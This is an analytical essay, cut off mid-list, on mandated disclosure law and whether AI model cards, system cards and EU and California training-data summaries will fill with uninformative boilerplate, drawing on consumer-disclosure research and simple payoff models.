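# Mandated Disclosure, Boilerplate and AI Model Cards: Does the Record of Consumer Forms Predict Empty Compliance?

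## What disclosure forms, model cards and system cards are

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on one party to give information to another party, to the public or to a regulator. Banks, food makers and listed companies have had such duties for decades. The European Union and some American states, including California, now place similar duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who must document, for example, the data used to build their models. Many developers published similar information before any law required it. A model card is a structured document on one AI model, covering its uses, training, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document on a released AI system, including its safeguards and safety tests.

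According to much of the research on the older forms, a firm can fill in every line and still tell the reader very little. Three terms help describe how this happens. The *discloser* is the firm that must fill in the form. The *recipient* is whoever the form is for, such as a consumer, a business buyer, a researcher or a regulator. A *template* is a fixed set of headings or questions that every discloser answers.

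### One field, four answers

Most AI templates have a field for training data, meaning the text, images or other material from which the model learned. A discloser can leave this field blank or give a generic, specific or false answer.

Some model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, have blank answers. The site's software can generate an unfilled card, and one card that nobody edited still has the placeholder "More Information Needed" under training data.

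OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a generic description of the model's training data. Its section on data and training has one sentence about the datasets, which states that the model, "like OpenAI's other models", learned from "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

A specific answer can be even shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample card for a smile detector, which describes the training data in four words, "CelebA, training data split". CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs, so a reader can look at the pictures.

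If the developers of the smile detector had also trained it on the photographs set aside for testing and had written the same four words, that answer would be false and the test scores would overstate the model's performance. A reader would not be able to tell this from the card.

The generic answer is *boilerplate*, wording that would be equally true of many other firms or products and so tells the reader little about this one. OpenAI comes close to admitting this in its sentence's opening words, which it had also used for GPT-5 and used again for GPT-5.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* likewise describes the training data as a "large-scale, diverse collection of data", the same description the company gave for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash. These cards grew out of a voluntary practice, but their wording is easily reused in documents that the law requires. OpenAI's *Training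 Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers the company's systems together, repeats the GPT-5 card's list of sources almost word for word, including information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

A clerk who checks only whether each field contains text will catch blank answers and pass all others. Boilerplate answers are usually true, so the clerk would have to compare them with what other developers wrote to see that they are generic. False answers look the same as accurate, specific ones, and catching them would take facts from outside the form.

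Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) examined 132 documents, nearly all of them voluntary, in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They first tried to judge how well each document covered its subject, but their raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether a topic appeared at all. Under such a rule, a card that offers only "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model) can get the same credit for describing the model's proper inputs as Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a detector of people and bags. Nvidia gave the image dimensions and warned that the detector may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

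A stricter check can catch a generic answer when the form specifies exactly what belongs in the field. The EU's required form has a field for a list of large public datasets. For its Gemma 4 model, Google wrote only that the data came from "various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research". In AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin scored that part of the form at about 5% for completeness and 100% for correctness. The graders behind Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a voluntary index, were told by Google that it acquires data "using most of these industry methods". They gave the answer zero and marked it "Not disclosed". Both sets of graders treated boilerplate as a missing answer, but recognizing it took a person who knew what the field was for.

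### What mandated disclosure is for

Lawmakers usually require disclosure to help people make better choices, to put pressure on firms or to create evidence. A borrower who sees two interest rates side by side can pick the lower one. A firm that must publish an embarrassing figure has a reason to improve it first, even if few people will read it. A regulator or court can hold a firm to a written statement. Boilerplate serves none of these purposes, because it offers no basis for choosing, contains nothing embarrassing and is very hard to prove false.

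A bank's privacy notice is meant mainly to help customers make choices. American banks must tell customers what personal information they collect, who they share it with and how customers can limit some of the sharing. Many use a standard form designed by federal regulators, with a table that lists reasons for sharing and a yes or no beside each. American securities rules also require listed companies to describe in their annual reports the risks of investing in their shares, but companies write these descriptions in their own words, often at length. A warning that competition could reduce sales would be true of almost any listed company. The risk descriptions are mainly for investors, though they also become evidence if shareholders later sue.

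The EU's training-data summary, a public description of what went into a model, is more useful as evidence than as a guide to choosing a product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should help copyright holders assess what types of content a developer used and whether the developer respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) adds that people might also use it to exercise data protection rights. Some of the summary's important readers may therefore have a claim against the developer, which gives the developer an obvious reason to be vague.

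### Where model cards came from

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card after a series of flaws in AI systems were discovered too late. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, were already in use when the public learned that they made more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card was a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It would break down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them, because a single overall accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model fails badly for one group. Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections and included a card for a smile detector as an example.

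| Section | What the developer enters | On the smile-detector card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended Use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Fun or assistive photo applications; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may change performance | Tested by age and gender; race, camera and lighting noted as relevant |
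| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, preparation | CelebA test split |
| Training Data | The same detail if possible, a minimum otherwise | CelebA training split |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and combination | Far more false "smiles" among the pictures of older men it labelled as smiling |
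| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded as binary |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed model cards, says the training-data section "May not be possible to provide in practice." It accepts that the data might be proprietary and proposes a minimum instead, such as how the data divides among groups. It also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper doubts that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits alongside them.

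Hugging Face did the most to spread the format. In 2022 it published a new template alongside its *Model Card Guidebook*, whose three authors include Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the original proposal. The template keeps most of the original subjects and adds fields for hardware, computing hours, carbon emissions, technical specifications, sample code and the card's authors. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone who understands how technology and society interact. It suggests one or two sentences on training data, ideally with a link to fuller documentation. It also acknowledges that people mostly use the evaluation section for overall benchmark scores, although the main purpose of the original card was to break results down by group. The template is optional, and Hugging Face's *Building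 a model card* says developers can publish a model on the site without any card.

### How system cards differ

A model is often one part of a larger product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which might flag harmful posts in one system and help recommend posts in another. A reader could not learn which from a card for the classifier alone. Meta's first system card, a voluntary pilot, therefore covered the whole process that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, describes a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data.

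The leading AI developers now use the name for something different, a long safety report on a new model. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists sections up to page 210. The card covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and how the model behaves when nobody is supervising it closely, among many other topics. It describes the training data in one paragraph, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and AI-generated data, though it does name the company's web crawler.

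OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is just as uneven. It covers the datasets in one sentence, but reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also kept correcting the card after release, including the results of a health benchmark that it had set up wrongly. Since a single card can vary this much, it makes more sense to apply the four kinds of answer to each field than to call the whole card generic or specific.

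OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own headings, so system cards are harder to compare than documents written to one template. System cards began as voluntary publications, but their legal status has become less clear. Anthropic now refers in its card to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

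### What people do with a template

A template can serve as a list of questions, as a source of ready-made answers, or as input to software that writes the document. These uses have different effects on what the recipient learns.

A template used as a list of questions can draw out facts that a developer would not have volunteered. The day before the GPT-6 Astra system card appeared, OpenAI completed the form that EU law requires for the same model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), names the public web archive Common Crawl as a source, and gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of collection. None of that is in the system card's sentence on datasets. The questions did not always produce specific answers. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, OpenAI gave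 only categories such as "legal and government resources". When asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders, it ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no".

In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the eight people surveyed found the sections on uses and on risks and limitations the hardest to write. The company collected wording from existing cards, favouring text that recurred on much-downloaded models, and offered it to authors as ready-made prompts for the section on bias, risks and limitations. It reports that the number of cards went up, but that number doesn't measure whether the extra cards were informative. The prompts also supply shared wording for the section where facts about the particular model matter most. The unedited card described earlier is an extreme case. Its risk section is empty, but a check for completeness would count the recommendation beneath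 it as done, because that field is already filled in with the statement that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model".

Software can do more of the work of completing these documents. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers separate "automatable" templates for the technical documentation of data, models and applications that the EU AI Act requires. Specific answers become easy to produce if a program copies test scores from the records of a training run, but generic and false answers also become easy to produce if it writes fluent paragraphs from the headings alone.

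### The case for templates

Templates can be useful. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a standard format so that people choosing between models could compare them, and the European Commission had a related aim. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". The form's fixed size bands let readers compare two models, but only crudely. OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, images, audio and video, and because the highest band for text has no upper limit, a model trained on 11 trillion tokens would look the same as one trained on 100 trillion.

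Templates also save work because developers do not each have to decide what to cover. Under the scheme Lucaj and colleagues propose, a data team documents a dataset once, and the people who build models with it refer to that record. Small developers without a legal department probably gain the most.

The best argument for a template may be that it makes gaps visible. In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues compared 90 voluntary cards with the nine original sections and found that only 39 had information on training data and five were essentially empty. Such gaps are much harder to count in free-form essays. The required EU forms are an even better example. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The form has a field for domain names, so anyone who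 opens a summary can see the omission, though the researchers had trouble finding many of the summaries.

Developers can also fill in the same template and produce documents that differ widely in usefulness. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, with usefulness grades ranging from A+ for the French developer Pleias to F for Microsoft's Phi-4.

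The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that mandated disclosure generally fails, and much of the older record supports them. For AI, it is still an open question whether the documents that developers write to satisfy documentation duties will inform anybody, and how anyone could tell. Most of the evidence so far comes from voluntary cards, which developers were free not to write. A developer under a legal duty has to write something, and may well write boilerplate where it would otherwise have written nothing.

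## Why a firm fills in a form and says nothing

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) made the best-known case against required forms in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argued that a disclosure law works only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients each do a difficult job well, and that this rarely happens. They drew mainly on legally required disclosures, such as loan terms, medical consent forms and campus crime reports.

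### The case against mandated disclosure

A disclosure law often begins with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its house to foreclosure. Voters want lawmakers to act, and disclosure is easy to vote for because it costs the government almost nothing, leaves prices and products alone, and appeals both to people who trust markets and to people who care about personal choice. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit, by 92 votes to none. Companies seldom fight such laws hard, because the alternative might be stricter. They would "rather disclose than be regulated", as Ben-Shahar (2014) put it in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. If a form then fails, lawmakers tend to add to it, since someone can always name a fact that would have helped the latest victim.

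Lawmakers also have to decide what belongs in the form, and their rules can be too vague or too detailed. A rule that doctors must mention whatever a reasonable patient would think significant gives them little help in choosing from a list of 26 side effects for aspirin. The Federal Reserve's Regulation Z, which told lenders how to comply with the Truth in Lending Act, became so complicated that, according to a legal scholar whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote, the Federal Reserve's own pamphlets on compliance did not comply.

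Many firms do not want to follow disclosure rules, and even those that do may struggle to. Lawmakers usually impose a disclosure duty because they think firms are holding something back, and those firms may continue to do so after the law passes. A firm that can choose its own words can make them flattering. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen care, and more often they presented the payments as rewards for good care. A firm can also obey the letter of the law and ignore its purpose. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single boilerplate consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure.

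A firm that fills in a form and says nothing runs little legal risk. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider a discloser who cares only about the courts, and conclude that the courts will do "not much". Most poor disclosures hurt nobody badly enough to provoke a lawsuit. Patients, for example, rarely sue over informed consent except as an addition to a malpractice claim, and they seldom win much.

Their longest example shows that even a form full of numbers can be unreliable. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish annual figures on campus crime. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by the number of victims but robberies by the number of incidents. One expert who audits colleges had never found a campus in full compliance. Other experts suspected that many colleges copied their figures from a program sold to police departments, and that some manipulated the figures. The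 law also gives colleges a reason not to encourage students to report crimes, because more reports make a campus look more dangerous.

The last obstacle is the people who receive the forms. Few want to study every decision they face, and many lack the background to understand the documents. Even a clear form is only one of many. An American home buyer receives at least 50 forms when signing a mortgage, according to Ben-Shahar, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total. Experiments can test whether people really ignore such forms, but a firm that merely expects them to has little reason to spend money on good answers.

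### What the critics got right

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agreed with roughly 85% of this argument. His main objection was that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never said what would count as success, so any disclosure law could be judged a success or a failure depending on the standard chosen. He separated two aims that need different tests. A "static" disclosure is meant to help people choose among the products already on sale, so it fails if nobody uses it to choose. A "dynamic" disclosure is meant to give sellers a reason to improve their products, and it could succeed even if most buyers never look at it.

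The best evidence for this second effect comes from *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays in The Regulatory Review on the book-length version of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. Ginger Zhe Jin, who has studied restaurant hygiene grades, gave several examples. After Medicare, the American public health insurer, published ratings of kidney dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with bad ratings, although the ratings did not change how many patients came. Some of that fall could be chance, since a centre rated after an unusually bad year will tend to do better in the next. A duty to report contaminants led large water utilities to cut their violations by 30% to 44%, although customers could hardly switch to another supply. Some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90% before they had filed their first required reports.

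Jin also argued that firms manipulate a disclosure only if they think somebody will act on it. This applies to some boilerplate too. A developer that is deliberately vague about one field, while answering the fields around it precisely, probably believes the missing facts matter to someone.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the most developed account of when disclosure works. It describes a cycle in which a firm publishes a fact, users take it into account and change what they do, and the firm notices and changes its own behaviour. The cycle can break at any point. Shoppers might ignore the nutrition label on a packet of cookies, in which case the law has no effect. They might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, in which case the law has an unintended effect. The law succeeds only if shoppers end up with healthier diets.

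According to Fung and colleagues, the cycle keeps going when the information fits into decisions that people already make. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in their window the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, where people see it as they decide where to eat. Restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Customers' reactions must also fit into the firm's own routines, such as watching its sales and asking why they fell. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, called this "double-sided embeddedness" the most important condition for success.

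Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, took a position between the two camps. Fung and colleagues had judged six of the eight American policies they examined most closely to be at least moderately effective, but Bubb doubted that three-quarters of all disclosure laws work. He also rejected Ben-Shahar and Schneider's proposal to presume against disclosure, and he used restaurant grades to explain why. One study found that the grades in Los Angeles reduced foodborne illness by 20%, but a later study of San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score in the next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that accurate grading is hard. Bubb thought it more useful to ask what Los Angeles had done differently, and he wanted regulators to judge each disclosure on its own evidence.

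Two other contributors to the series in The Regulatory Review disagreed about what the failures mean. Eric Orts complained that the book mixed up required disclosures with terms that companies' lawyers write to protect their clients, such as the long iTunes agreement. He thought securities disclosure might fare better, partly because accountants certify the figures and investors can sue over lies. Lauren Willis argued that bad disclosure is a symptom of weak regulation, "a fig leaf for not regulating". She also pointed out that a firm that makes thousands of sales can spread the cost of elaborate boilerplate over all of them, while it is never worth one customer's time to understand every term.

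The critics' examples are persuasive, but most are a limited guide to AI documents because they involve letters or numbers with a fixed meaning, such as a restaurant grade, a death rate or the quantity of a named chemical. A firm can't report these in generic terms, and in several cases an inspector or public agency produced them. Much of a model card, by contrast, is prose that the developer writes and can keep generic.

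Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reply to their critics in The Regulatory Review, *Response to Disclosurites*, narrows their claim to information that one party to a transaction must give the other. It leaves out reports that a government demands for its own use, such as tax returns. This excludes much of AI documentation, including technical files written for a regulator. A public training-data summary also fits awkwardly, because some of its main readers are copyright holders who have bought nothing from the developer. Their account of disclosers is easier to extend, because a firm can send vague prose to a regulator as easily as to a customer, although a regulator can send it back.

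### When silence gives a firm away

A well-known result in economics suggests that mandatory disclosure laws should hardly be necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, good firms will reveal their quality voluntarily and buyers will treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose three firms sell products worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer. Buyers know that these three qualities exist but not which firm sells which. If all three firms stay silent, buyers will pay each of them the average, 60. The best firm can get 90 by proving its product's quality, so it does. Buyers now know that a silent firm is selling either the 60 or the 30, and will pay only 45. The middle firm therefore reveals its quality and gets 60. Only the worst firm is left, so buyers can infer that its product is worth 30 even if it stays silent.

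The same reasoning should apply to vague answers, since they also withhold information. A fully sceptical reader who learned only that a model's training data was "diverse" would assume the worst data that fits that description, so the developer would gain nothing from boilerplate. But this result depends on three assumptions, all of which are doubtful for AI documentation.

Buyers must be able to check what firms tell them. If the worst firm can falsely advertise a quality score of 90 without being caught, buyers can't trust the best firm's 90 either, and they go back to paying a price based on average quality. A reader of a model card usually cannot inspect the training data, so an honest developer may get little credit for describing it.

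Buyers must also notice when a firm stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Bubb cites evidence that they often don't, since filmgoers overestimate the quality of films that studios hide from critics before release. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Jin reported in The Regulatory Review that only 57.6% of inspections led to a grade posted online, and that 48% of the restaurants that stayed silent had received an A. Inspectors had already produced these grades, so the grades were easy to check and probably easy to disclose. Restaurants with an A most likely did not expect customers to think worse of them for staying silent.

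Salad dressing offers the best case for requiring disclosure when buyers are inattentive. Before 1990, American producers usually put nutrition labels on low-fat dressings and left them off high-fat ones. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and once the law required labels, sales of the fattest ones fell significantly. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, labels could not have lowered their opinion of any of them. Bubb considers the study of these sales the most convincing on the question. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes were already shifting towards low-fat food and that people who give up one fatty food often eat more of another. Their second point concerns health and does not explain why shoppers misjudged the unlabelled bottles.

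A firm may also stay silent because disclosure costs too much. Suppose that revealing quality costs 20 in the invented example. The best firm still discloses, because it keeps 70 instead of 60. The middle firm would keep only 40 by disclosing but gets 45 by staying silent, so disclosure stops there. At a cost of 35, even the best firm stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 55 instead of 60. An AI developer's costs go well beyond the time spent writing a specific answer, which may help a competitor or give a copyright holder grounds to sue. A good developer may therefore be just as vague as a bad one, so readers should be careful about treating vagueness as proof of guilt.

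### Compliance as a symbol

The explanation so far assumes that a firm calculates its interests and knows it is being evasive. The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered one that does not require this. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s and later, which banned discrimination but did not spell out what an employer had to do. Employers created visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these changed how employers treated their staff, and others changed very little. Lawyers and personnel managers spread the measures among employers as good practice. Judges then came to accept them as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they worked. The organisations that the law was meant to control therefore helped to decide what it required.

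Edelman's evidence concerns offices and procedures, so it applies to forms only by analogy, though the analogy seems close. A compliance team may sincerely believe that a complete, well-formatted document satisfies the law. If the first developers to fill in a new form answer vaguely and the regulator accepts it, other firms can safely copy their wording. The risk of punishment for vagueness then falls further, because a regulator will find it awkward to penalise one firm for a sentence it has accepted from twenty others. The regulator's response to the first few documents would therefore matter a great deal.

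### A worked example

These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A firm must fill in one field. A generic answer costs 1 to write. A specific answer costs 5, adds 10 in expected legal exposure and earns 4 from readers who value it. The fine for a bad answer is 50, and the chance of being fined is 50% for a blank and 2% for a generic answer.

| Answer | Cost of writing | Legal exposure | Reward from readers | Expected fine | Payoff |
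|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| Generic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Specific | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −11 |

The firm gives the generic answer. Without the law there would be no fines, and the payoffs would be 0 for a blank, −1 for a generic answer and −11 for a specific one, so the firm would leave the field empty. The law therefore replaces a blank with a generic answer, from which the reader learns nothing.

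The regulator has to increase the expected fine for generic answers. Punishing blanks more severely would not help, since the firm has already stopped leaving them. If *p* is the chance of a fine for a generic answer, the payoff from giving one is −1 − 50*p*, which drops below −11 once *p* is above 20%. The regulator could instead leave the chance at 2% and raise the fine from 50 to more than 500.

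Even under weak enforcement, the firm would give a specific answer if the legal exposure from it were below 1 instead of 10, or if the reward from readers were above 13 instead of 4. A large customer that refuses to buy without the facts might provide that reward, but scattered members of the public probably would not.

The table leaves out the false answer. Suppose that a false answer costs 1 to write, earns the same 4 from readers who believe it, avoids the legal exposure by hiding the awkward fact, and brings the fine of 50 if discovered. It then beats the generic answer whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the regulator then fines 30% of generic answers, an honest specific answer beats a generic one, but a false answer beats both when the chance of discovery is below 28%. A regulator that punishes vagueness without checking the facts could therefore cause firms to replace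 harmless boilerplate with lies. These incentives don't imply that most developers will lie, because real firms have scruples and penalties for deliberate fraud are often much heavier than penalties for a poor answer.

### Five predictions

These arguments lead to five predictions about documents written under a legal duty.

1. Where a law punishes blanks and does not punish vagueness, generic answers will replace the blanks. Required documents should have fewer empty fields than voluntary ones on the same subject, without having many more specific answers. The prediction fails if the duty turns most of the blanks into facts.

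2. Fields that create legal or commercial risk will stay generic, while harmless fields become specific. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, note that firms may see disclosure as a threat to their reputation or markets, and that threat is not equal for every line of a form. The fairest test compares fields within one document, because the same firm wrote them under the same law. OpenAI's EU form for GPT-6 Astra, precise about dates and vague about websites, fits the prediction, but one form cannot settle the matter, and some answers are vague simply because the facts are hard to collect.

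3. Wording will converge across firms and then stay the same for years. Copying is cheap, and a sentence that a regulator has already accepted is safer than a new one. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because similar products deserve similar descriptions. It becomes much stronger if the products or their risks change and the text doesn't.

4. Answers will be specific where a capable reader can reward or punish the firm for how well it answers. Such a reader might be a business customer with a choice of suppliers, or a regulator that rejects incomplete forms. A copyright holder who can sue over the contents of an answer, but has no power to demand a better one, has the opposite effect and gives the firm a reason to stay vague. The prediction therefore depends on what the reader can punish, as well as on how expert the reader is.

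5. Accuracy will be poor where nobody checks. The colleges that may have copied their crime figures from a program had specific numbers in every box, and a count of names, dates and figures would have rated their reports highly. Some errors will be deliberate, but many will come from confusing definitions, old data or staff who never learn that they made a mistake. Testing this prediction takes evidence from outside the form, so it is the hardest of the five to test.

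## What AI documentation laws accept as compliance, and how they are enforced

The first of the five predictions is that firms will write boilerplate where a law penalizes blank answers but accepts vague ones. Whether AI laws accept vague answers depends partly on their wording, because a regulator can hardly fine a firm for an answer that the wording allows, and partly on whether anyone checks the answers.

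The table compares what eight duties accept as compliance and how they are enforced. Seven come from legislation, and the eighth comes from a US budget office memorandum that tells federal agencies what to obtain from companies selling them AI. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Courts and regulators have not yet ruled on most of these texts, so the column on generic answers is only an interpretation of their wording.

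| Duty | Recipient | Fixed fields | Would a generic answer fit the words? | Who checks | Most that a bad answer can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI: technical file on a general-purpose AI model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Size, design, training method, data, computing power, energy | Not for numbers; possibly for prose | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
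| Article 53 and Annex XII: information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Tasks, licence, input and output limits, type and origin of data | Possibly, but it must give them "a good understanding" of the model | AI Office, helped by customers' reports | The same |
| Article 53: training-data summary | The public, especially copyright holders | The Commission's template | Yes in many fields; no for large public datasets and top websites | AI Office | The same |
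| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical file on a high-risk system | National authorities and, for some products, outside certifiers | Design, data, tests, human oversight, risk management | Less easily, because it must include signed test reports | Often the developer first, then national authorities | The same |
| California's SB 53: transparency report | The public | Seven basic facts, plus four summaries from large developers | Yes, for the summaries | State attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
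| California's AB 2013: training-data summary | The public | Twelve topics | Probably | State attorney general, under another law | No penalty of its own |
| New York City's Local Law 144: audit of hiring software | Job applicants and the public | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | No | City consumer and worker department | $500 at first, then up to $1,500 per violation |
| US budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Federal agencies buying language models | A list of documents, including model or system cards | Probably | The buying agency | A lost sale |

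### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose AI model. That phrase is vague, and the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". But developers must use the template the European Commission published in July 2025, and its instructions are much more exact than the Act.

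The template requires different amounts of detail for different sources. A developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, used to train the model. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed that threshold, and sometimes none will. For example, a developer that drew equally on 40 public text datasets, at 2.5% each, could describe them all in general terms. The Commission does, however, forbid developers to split a dataset to stay below the threshold.

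Developers have to disclose far less about licensed data. A developer that has bought text licences from publishers only has to tick "Yes" and "Text", so a firm with one small licence gives the same answer as a firm with fifty large ones. The Commission reasons that the publishers already know about the agreements because they signed them, which is true but doesn't help a researcher. The developer has to name private datasets obtained from anyone else only if the public already knows about them. The size bands are also deliberately broad.

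The Commission therefore intended much of the vagueness in completed summaries. It describes the template as the result of a "careful balancing exercise" between readers' rights and developers' trade secrets. Anyone who grades these summaries has to distinguish fields where a firm gave less detail than the template required from those where it wasn't required to give more.

The field for websites is one of the strict ones. Developers must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. OpenAI gave only categories of website for GPT-6 Astra, which seems to fall short of this. Its best defence would be that the Commission's explanatory notice twice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form". This defence is arguable but looks weak, because the phrase is an odd description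 of a list of names and a footnote to the same passage repeats the 10% rule.

A false answer is much harder for the AI Office to catch than a missing one. The office may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand changes, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used material from a given website.

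Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. They may omit information that is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify each gap. An explained gap is more useful than boilerplate because the reader at least learns that the developer does not have the information.

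### Files for regulators and buyers

Article 53 also requires two documents that the public does not normally see. The first is a technical file, described in Annex XI, that the developer must keep ready for the AI Office and national authorities. It covers the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training method, the "type and provenance" of the data, the number of data points, and the computing power and energy used. The second, described in Annex XII, is one the developer must give to companies that build products on the model. It also covers the type and origin of the data, but not the number of data points. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both requirements, unless the model is one of the most advanced. They must still publish the training-data summary.

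The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a Model Documentation Form that combines the two lists and marks who receives each answer. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. A signatory records the number of parameters to two significant figures for the AI Office, but the rules allow it to give business customers only a range.

The prose fields leave more room for boilerplate. "Text from public websites and licensed sources" arguably gives the type and provenance of the data, but it is true of nearly every language model. Annex XII has a better safeguard than Annex XI, because the information must give customers "a good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Boilerplate fails that standard, and a company trying to build a product would probably notice. Signatories to the code also promise to answer customers' requests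 for further information, normally within 14 days. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for these customers, as well as tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

If the fourth prediction is right, these private documents should be more specific than the public ones. Outsiders will find this hard to check because they cannot read the private documents.

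The Act requires more documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 11 requires a technical file that gives authorities the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form". Under Annex IV, the file must include design choices, where the data came from, how the developer labelled and cleaned it, how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Signing a report gives an employee a personal reason to care whether it is true. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, developers assess their own compliance before they start selling.

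These duties have no enforcement record because they do not apply yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Omnibus, a recent amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

The US federal government has used its purchasing power to seek documentation from AI vendors. Under the budget office's memorandum of December 2025, which carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, agencies buying a large language model should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, its model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems. Most large vendors had already written such documents, so a card full of boilerplate could probably pass. But an agency can refuse to buy until the vendor provides better documentation.

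### When a system card counts as a legal report

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a "transparency report" with each new model. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None concerns training data. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of four more things:

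- their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
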